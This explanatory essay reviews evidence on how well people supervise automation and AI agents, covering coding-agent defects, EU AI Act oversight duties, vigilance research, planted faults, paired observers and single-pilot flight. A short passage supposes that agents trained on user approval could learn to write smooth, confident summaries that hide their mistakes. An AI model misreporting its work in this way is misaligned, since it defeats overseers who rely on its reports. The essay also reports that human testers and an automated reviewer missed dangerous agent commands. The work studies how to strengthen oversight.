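Participants found 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) in tasks directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly makes people more careful. That would fit the 1993 flight simulation, in which people monitored better when the automation's reliability varied. But if the extra care had simply worn off, detection should have returned to about 39%, the rate for silent defects that came before the visible failure.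 The 9% is surprisingly low, but it comes from only six people, and the paper's breakdowns disagree by one defect, which would double the figure if it belonged there.

Participants improved over the study, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier code had performed. The improvement could come from feedback, practice or both. Outside a laboratory, a user may not learn about a silent defect for months, if ever. The 39% figure is not a general rate for catching agents' mistakes, because the tasks were short and unimportant to the participants, and the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

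### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's argument that skills decline without practice to AI agents, but only part of their evidence comes from people who supervise agents.

| Claim | Main evidence | Direct or borrowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors struggle to stay engaged | Developers' accounts of using coding agents | Direct, but self-reported |
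| Supervisors rely on shortcuts | A study of experienced developers who used agents | Direct |
| Use of AI weakens skills | Studies of colonoscopy and essay writing | Borrowed |
| Passive monitoring reduces situation awareness | Bainbridge, and Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment | Borrowed |
| Careless approval makes later agents harder to supervise | Reasoning, with some support from studies of chatbots that flatter their users | Hypothesis |

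Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu's study found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. *Looks Fine to Me* supports the second point. But these shortcuts don't show that developers have lost the ability to check, since they might check well if they had a reason to.

The borrowed studies do concern lost abilities, but in other settings. A doctor who looks for growths with an AI system's help is still doing the examination, and someone who writes an essay with a chatbot isn't supervising anything that acts on its own. These studies make the argument plausible, but they don't show whether a programmer's judgement would fade, or how fast.

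The last claim in the table is about how companies train agents. If they treat a user's approval as a sign of good work, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour agents that write smooth, confident summaries. Mistakes would then be harder to notice, and users would approve more work carelessly. Each step is possible, but Mitchell and colleagues give no measurements of the whole cycle. Developers could also break the cycle by training agents on whether their work was correct instead of whether the user approved it.

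Proving that supervision harms supervisors would require testing people before and after months of supervising agents, and comparing them with people who kept working by hand. If supervision does harm them, people with more experience of agents should find fewer defects, other things being equal. In *Looks Fine to Me*, they didn't, but this is a weak test because the study was small and experience may also teach people what to look for. One person interviewed for the same project did say that their coding skills were "getting rusty".

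Mitchell and colleagues give two replies to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The first is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The second is that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. The first reply explains why supervising agents is harder, but not why people couldn't improve. The better results in the second half of *Looks Fine to Me* suggest that they can, at least when they find out what they missed.

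Another objection is that future agents will be reliable enough not to need supervision. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has shown this yet and that current laws and safety policies depend on human supervisors.

### Which users check more carefully?

Several studies relate people's traits to how much they rely on AI, though most of the evidence concerns advice from a machine rather than actions by an agent. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) reviews findings that people who enjoy effortful thinking are less likely to follow wrong advice from AI. It also reports that more trusting students follow the advice more. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites similar evidence that people with more initial trust in automation examine its answers less. But people with little trust also dismissed correct answers, so a distrustful supervisor could make a different kind of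 mistake.

The experiment *Algorithm, expert, or both?* measured the five broad personality traits. People who scored higher on openness to experience relied less on an AI system's advice, as did older people. The result for openness (p = 0.035) is fragile, because testing five unrelated traits gives about a 23% chance of at least one significant result by luck. Confidence had a clearer effect. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a 0–100 scale, made people about half a percentage point less likely to change it after seeing the advice. Relying less on advice doesn't necessarily mean checking it, since a stubborn person can ignore good advice without looking at it.

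None of these results is about risk tolerance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, comes closer. It found that how closely software practitioners monitored an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and practical matters such as time and fatigue. But how risky a task feels is risk perception, like Dana's view of the warning at the chemical plant. Someone like Lee could see the same risk and still let the agent continue.

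Permission settings might reveal more about risk tolerance than individual approvals. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions with its coding agent began with permission checks switched off. Some of those users may accept more risk to work faster. Others may think the agent is safe, or be working on a spare computer where it can do little damage.

### What does Article 14 ask of human overseers?

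The European Union's AI Act requires human supervision of "high-risk" AI systems. These include some systems used in recruitment, education, credit and policing, and some used in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants could count as high-risk, but one that writes ordinary software usually would not.

The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies that supply such a system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table compares these with the evidence on how well people do them.

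| What the law wants overseers to be able to do | How realistic is it? |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Difficult when errors are rare or look plausible |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Easy to teach, but instructions don't reliably prevent the bias |
| Interpret the output correctly | Depends on skill, and some programmers misread evidence they had produced themselves |
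| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Realistic if they notice the problem and have the authority |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | Mostly a design problem, but useful only if they notice in time |

The first three requirements are mainly about knowledge and the last two about power. A company can give an overseer a stop button more easily than the ability to recognise when to press it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites an account on which an effective overseer also needs self-control and the motivation to do the job properly. In the study's workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

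*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This shows that trained professionals can fail to overrule an AI even when they have the power to. Because the figure is a share of errors rather than of all decisions, it doesn't show that the clinicians did worse with AI than without it.

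Article 14 requires a system to enable people to oversee it effectively, but does not strictly require those people to succeed. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign competent, trained staff with enough authority to oversee it. For some systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The second check adds less protection if both people trust the system for the same reason.

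Testing compliance is difficult for the same reason. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments, which take a lot of work and must cover many settings. Even a good experiment can leave a wide margin of error. If an overseer catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the overseer's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

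These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It also weakened a general duty on training. Organisations no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about AI, but they must take measures that support their learning.

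Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, say that the Act's drafters did not have agents in mind, and they list oversight among five problems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's work afterwards is not enough when its actions are irreversible, and calls for confirmation requests before high-impact steps. Such requests are sensible in principle, but Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands when asked to confirm them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* also cites a legal scholar, Fink, who warns that overseers may become a "liability sponge" and take the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

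## What helps people supervise, and what does not?

An organisation that does not want its supervisors simply to take the blame for failures has to give them a realistic chance of preventing them. The right remedy depends on why the supervisor is struggling. A rest break might help someone whose attention has faded, but not someone who trusts a machine too much or a pilot who has forgotten how to fly. Predictive displays make it easier to control a machine that responds with a delay, but they don't help a supervisor who isn't looking at them.

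### Shorter watches

Sharpe and Tyndall recommend rotation schedules based on attention research in *Designing for human attention*. European rules already limit airport security officers to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, after which they take a break or change tasks. This limit probably comes from laboratory vigilance studies rather than research on baggage screening, according to *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023).

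Longer screening sessions did little harm when Buser and colleagues tested them at an airport. For four months, 22 screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time while 19 others kept to the usual limit. The first group's detection of fake threats fell over time only when the workload was high. But these screeners could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the study is weaker evidence about a compulsory hour. Buser and colleagues also cite an earlier airport study in which the share of fake threats missed by screeners handling more than 5.4 bags a minute rose from 6% to 13% after half an hour.

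*Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 642,035 decisions by 1,482 screeners in sessions of up to 25 minutes. Detection fell slightly as a session went on. For a screener who catches 90% of fake threats, an increase of one standard deviation in time on task would lower that rate by about 0.2 percentage points, while moving from the noisy checkpoint to a quiet room would raise it by about 0.9 points. Differences between screeners were larger than either effect.

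The strongest evidence against compulsory breaks comes from breast screening. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 specialists who read the mammograms of 1.07 million women and chose their own breaks. At the start of a session, the specialists recalled 4.66% of women for further tests. By the 200th woman, they recalled 3.24% and worked about a quarter faster, with no significant change in the number of cancers they found. After a break, their rate of false alarms rose partly back to its earlier level. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that specialists should work in uninterrupted sessions of a length they choose.

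The evidence on false alarms is strong, but the evidence on missed cancers is less reassuring. The best estimate was that the odds of detection fell by 0.2% for every five women, or about 4% over 100 women. An earlier Norwegian study reported a 5% fall over the same number as some evidence of a vigilance decrement, so the two studies may agree more than their conclusions suggest. Over 200 women, the English data are compatible with anything from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

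Screeners and radiologists also have something new to look at every few seconds or minutes, unlike a supervisor in a quiet control room. Rotation has another drawback in a control room, since a 20-minute shift could end just as an operator had developed the feel for the plant that Bainbridge described. Breaks may still be worth having for other reasons. When Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had screeners work through a simulated hour, performance held up with or without breaks, but those without breaks reported more distress.

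### Practice at flying, and practice at failure

Manual practice should concentrate on the skills people lose. In Casner's Boeing 747 experiment, those were mostly mental skills rather than hand-flying. An hour of hand-flying in good weather would mostly rehearse what pilots can already do, so a simulator session with no map and a false airspeed reading would be more useful. The experiment didn't compare training schedules, so it doesn't show how often airlines should hold such sessions.

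Practice also can't restore situation awareness, because a pilot can't learn from it what is happening on the current flight. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* notes that people who take over after automation fails can do worse than people who never had it.

Training that exposes people to automation failures addresses complacency, and a little direct evidence supports it. Such training helped in Manzey's process-plant experiment, and the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* improved after learning what they had missed, though ordinary practice may explain some of that gain.

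Such training can make people overestimate how often failures happen if failures are much more common in training than at work. Suppose it convinces the warehouse clerk that one order in 100 is wrong, when the true figure is one in 1,000. The clerk will then check every order, spending about 1,000 minutes on 1,000 orders to save 400 minutes. That is a waste if a wrong order only takes up the clerk's time, but so much checking could be well worth it if a failure might kill someone.

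### Planted faults

When targets are rare, people miss more of them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% as targets fell from half of all images to one in 100. Airports therefore insert pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real bags, and tell screeners straight away whether they caught the fake. This makes threats seem more common and gives screeners feedback they almost never get from real threats.

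Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested planted targets on students searching for letters. In one experiment with 32 students, planted targets raised detection of the other targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms. Becker and colleagues interpret this kind of result as better sensitivity. A more lenient criterion could also explain it, because false alarms would have had to rise only from about 1% to 1.8%, and an experiment this small could miss that increase. The eye-tracking results are stronger evidence for better sensitivity. With planted targets, students failed to look at the target on 12.5% of the trials that had one, compared with 17.8% without them.

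In another experiment, students searched for two letters, but the researchers planted only one of them. Detection of the other letter did not improve. Planted faults may therefore prepare a supervisor for familiar failures but not for new ones.

In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) tested whether planted targets could replace a second reader. The planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic experiment, hits and false alarms both increased, and sensitivity stayed about the same. In the other experiment, people took 22.8 seconds to decide an image was clear, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial.

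Making people more willing to report a fault can help even if they get no better at recognizing one, provided a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Planted faults also make it possible to measure individual performance, since real faults are too rare to use for this. The screeners who worked longer in Buser's study saw an average of 287 fake threats each. That is enough to estimate the detection rate of someone who catches 90% to within about 3.5 percentage points.

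Fake test signals would need more care in an industrial plant than at an airport. An operator who believes a fake pressure reading may shut down a healthy reactor, and one who has seen many tests may mistake a real alarm for a test. The system has to reveal each test before anyone acts on it, and someone has to check that the test did not hide a real fault. At the airport in Buser's study, staff rescreened every bag that had been used for a test.

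### Handing tasks back and watching the watcher

Adaptive automation adjusts how much the computer does as circumstances change. According to *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, researchers introduced it because people monitored constant automation badly, and it occasionally gave them small manual tasks. This is consistent with the 1993 flight simulation, in which varying the automation's reliability helped. Sharpe and Tyndall say matching automation to workload can significantly improve performance, but they give no effect size.

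The timing of a handover matters. *Adaptive automation*, a paper on distracted driving, describes systems that could hand full control to a driver when they measure inattention. This would re-engage the driver, but it would also put someone in control who may need several seconds to understand the road. A scheduled handover, with a warning and when nothing is going wrong, avoids that danger but also interrupts people who were already paying attention.

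A system that reacts to a person's state has to measure that state correctly. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* warns that a credible measurement does not necessarily identify a psychological state, predict harm or justify intervening. A camera can detect whether a driver is looking at the road, but not whether the driver has understood what is happening there, as the crashes in Victor's test-track experiment showed.

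Cameras are more promising against the failure in Tempe, where the driver wasn't looking at the road. The driver looked down about six seconds before the collision. An alert after two seconds would have left four seconds before the collision. If the driver then needed three seconds to take over, as in the motorway example, hard braking in the remaining second would have cut the speed by about 16 mph. An alert after three seconds would have left no time to brake. An earlier alert gives more protection but also interrupts drivers who are checking a mirror or the speedometer, and drivers who hear many needless alerts may start to ignore them.

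The larger benefit might have come well before the crash, because a camera that also sent its alerts to a manager would have shown how often the driver was looking down.

### Managing risk tolerance without changing personalities

The chemical plant from the earlier example could replace Lee's judgement with a rule instead of trying to change Lee's tolerance for risk. If the rule requires a shutdown whenever the pressure passes a set value, neither Lee's tolerance nor Dana's misjudgement affects the decision, provided that they both follow it. A rule that used the neutral threshold and the same evidence as Lee would cut the cost of 10,000 readings from $3.42 million to $3.14 million.

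However, a rule usually uses less information than a person does. Under the same assumptions, the rule performs better than Lee only if its d′ is at least 1.89, compared with Lee's 2. A limit based on one gauge could easily do worse than a slightly reckless expert who reads five gauges.

People also have to obey the limit. The Chernobyl crew broke their limit, probably without knowing the margin's current value, and many of the airline pilots whom Wang and colleagues studied repeatedly exceeded monitored limits. We can't tell from these cases whether having limits makes work safer.

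Personal minimums are limits that pilots set for themselves before a flight, such as the lowest cloud or strongest crosswind they will accept. Setting them in advance is meant to keep deadlines from influencing the decision. In Knecht and Frazier's map experiment, pilots accepted more risk when fuel cost more and they were late, which supports this reasoning. Knecht and Frazier did not test whether a written limit would have prevented this, and neither did Hunter or Pauley.

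Supervisors have less to lose from a false alarm if they are protected when they stop an operation. A supervisor who expects blame that feels as bad as the shutdown will wait, like Lee, until the chance of a fault reaches 2%. Without the blame, the supervisor would catch about ten more faults per 10,000 readings but also order about 690 more needless shutdowns, so managers who promise protection must be ready to accept those shutdowns. The evidence for protection is indirect, because it comes from a correlation between better safety climates and fewer workplace accidents, not from a trial of protection.

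An employer can also require a second person's consent, but the effect depends on which decision requires it. Suppose two people judge independently, each with Lee's hit rate of 74% and false-alarm rate of 9%.

| Rule | Faults that lead to a shutdown | Normal readings that lead to a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 74% | 9% |
| Both must agree to continue | 93% | 17% |
| Both must agree to stop | 55% | 1% |

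If two tolerant supervisors must both agree to continue, they catch more faults than one neutral supervisor, who catches 84%, and they raise false alarms at almost the same rate. This is only a calculation, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the two supervisors judge independently.

### When are two observers better than one?

If each of two observers misses 20% of faults, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that both miss only 4%. The correct calculation is

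chance that both miss = 0.20 × chance that the second misses a fault the first has missed

The answer is 4% only if the second observer still misses just 20% of the faults that got past the first. But those faults are not a random sample, because many of them got past the first observer for a reason that applies to the second as well. Suppose most faults are clear and some are obscure:

| Kind of fault | Share of faults | Each observer misses | Both miss |
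|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Obscure | 20% | 80% | 64% |
| All faults | 100% | 20% | 13% |

Each observer still misses 20% overall, and neither influences the other, but together they miss 13%. Two people with the same screen, training and habits will find the same faults hard to spot. If they miss exactly the same ones, the second observer adds nothing. Chen and Howe cite visual search research in which one searcher tended to miss a target when the other did. Anthropic's testers and its automated reviewer also tended to miss the same dangerous commands.

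A partner can also make each person try less hard, which psychologists call social loafing. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, people in simulated chemical plants checked the automation less when they worked in pairs. In one study, the two members of a pair together checked no more of the automation's decisions than one person working alone. Two aviation studies found that pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals. If relaxing raised each observer's miss rate from 20% to 45%, a pair would do no better than one observer working alone, even if their misses were independent.

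An organisation can make two people less likely to miss the same things by giving the second person a different instrument or a different question, and by hiding the first person's verdict. The second person could also take over some of the first person's other work. Casner and Schooler's pilots missed far more callouts when they were busy, so a colleague who answers the radio might prevent more misses than one who watches the same altimeter.

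### Flying with one pilot awake

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether this could be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that it is.

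Their simulator experiments did not show lone pilots performing badly. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had been resting, and grogginess after waking had no measurable effect. But few pilots took part, and crews said they found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest. The case against the proposal rests mainly on things a second pilot does that no equipment yet replaces:

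- Cross-checking: One lone pilot who was dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned.
- Noticing incapacitation: In one simulation study, a colleague took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a pilot was incapacitated. Sensors are less accurate, and software that looks for strange control inputs may have nothing to go on during a long cruise.
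- Being ready to help: Earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking.
- Covering a toilet break: Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits on average, and the researchers tested shifts of two and a half hours.

Better sensors would face the same base-rate problem as human observers. If a pilot became incapacitated once in a million flying hours and a detector raised one false alarm every 1,000 hours, the detector would wake the sleeping pilot unnecessarily about 1,000 times for each real emergency. *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* (2026) adds that a lone pilot may not notice their own decline, and that most research on measuring mental fatigue uses simple laboratory tasks.

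A failure to demonstrate equal safety does not show that flying with a lone pilot is dangerous. The researchers could not assess some of the systems meant to support a lone pilot because manufacturers had not given them the details. It is still reasonable to expect the people proposing the change to prove that it is as safe. *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, from IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, calls the findings a "clear validation" of pilots' concerns. Both pilots and manufacturers have an interest in the outcome, since pilots' jobs are at stake and manufacturers have aircraft to sell.

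*EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (AIN, 2025) reports that the result was no surprise, because EASA had already said that cockpits would have to change first. EASA's rulemaking will now concentrate on new cockpit technology for two-pilot flights. That order seems sensible, since it allows a detector to be tested, including for how often it wakes people needlessly, while a second pilot is still in the cockpit.

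These findings are compatible with the experiments in which pairs caught no more autopilot failures than individuals. Those experiments tested only monitoring, while a second pilot also shares the work and can take over from a sick colleague. An airline could therefore still need a second pilot even if that person adds little to the monitoring of the autopilot.

### Doing without a human monitor

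If a person misses 20% of faults and adding a similar colleague reduces that only to 13%, it may be better to add a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone noticing. For example, if an automatic shutdown fails 2% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the person's misses, the person and the shutdown together would miss 0.4% of faults. In Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, emergency braking usually avoided the pedestrian even if the driver didn't look up.

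Automatic protection suits dangers that develop too fast for a person to diagnose. In 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided near Lake Constance. Feary and Roth's *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* recounts that a collision-avoidance system gave a crew one instruction and an air traffic controller almost immediately gave them a different one. The crew followed the controller, which turned out to be the mistake. Newer equipment can fly the avoidance manoeuvre itself when the autopilot is on, so the crew doesn't have to choose which instruction to follow.

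Safe shutdown is simpler, but the system needs a safe state to go to. A factory robot can stop where it is. A car that stops in a motorway lane is only slightly safer than one that drives on blindly, and an airliner has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. Where no safe state exists, designers can limit what the system is able to do. A coding agent with no access to the customer database cannot delete it, even if its user carelessly approves the action, but the agent also can't do legitimate work there.

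An automatic protection can fail at the same time as the system it protects if both rely on the same sensors. On Air France 447, the loss of reliable airspeed readings disabled both the autopilot and the stall protection.

The main argument against removing the human is that designers cannot foresee everything. Feary and Roth observe that automation has done well in settings designers can describe and control, such as driverless trains. Elsewhere, accidents often arise from combinations of events that nobody planned for. They cite Boeing figures for 75 fatal airliner accidents between 2003 and 2012, most of which involved no major component failure. After the 2011 tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, the written procedures no longer applied, and operators used car batteries to run sensors so they could check the state of the reactors.

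Neither example settles the matter. The Boeing figures cover accidents that human crews did not prevent and leave out flights that crews saved. At Fukushima, three reactors melted down despite the operators' ingenuity. But an automatic system would not have improvised with the car batteries, and the operators could do so because they had hours rather than seconds. They were improvising after everyone knew that something was wrong, which is very different from watching a gauge for signs of trouble.
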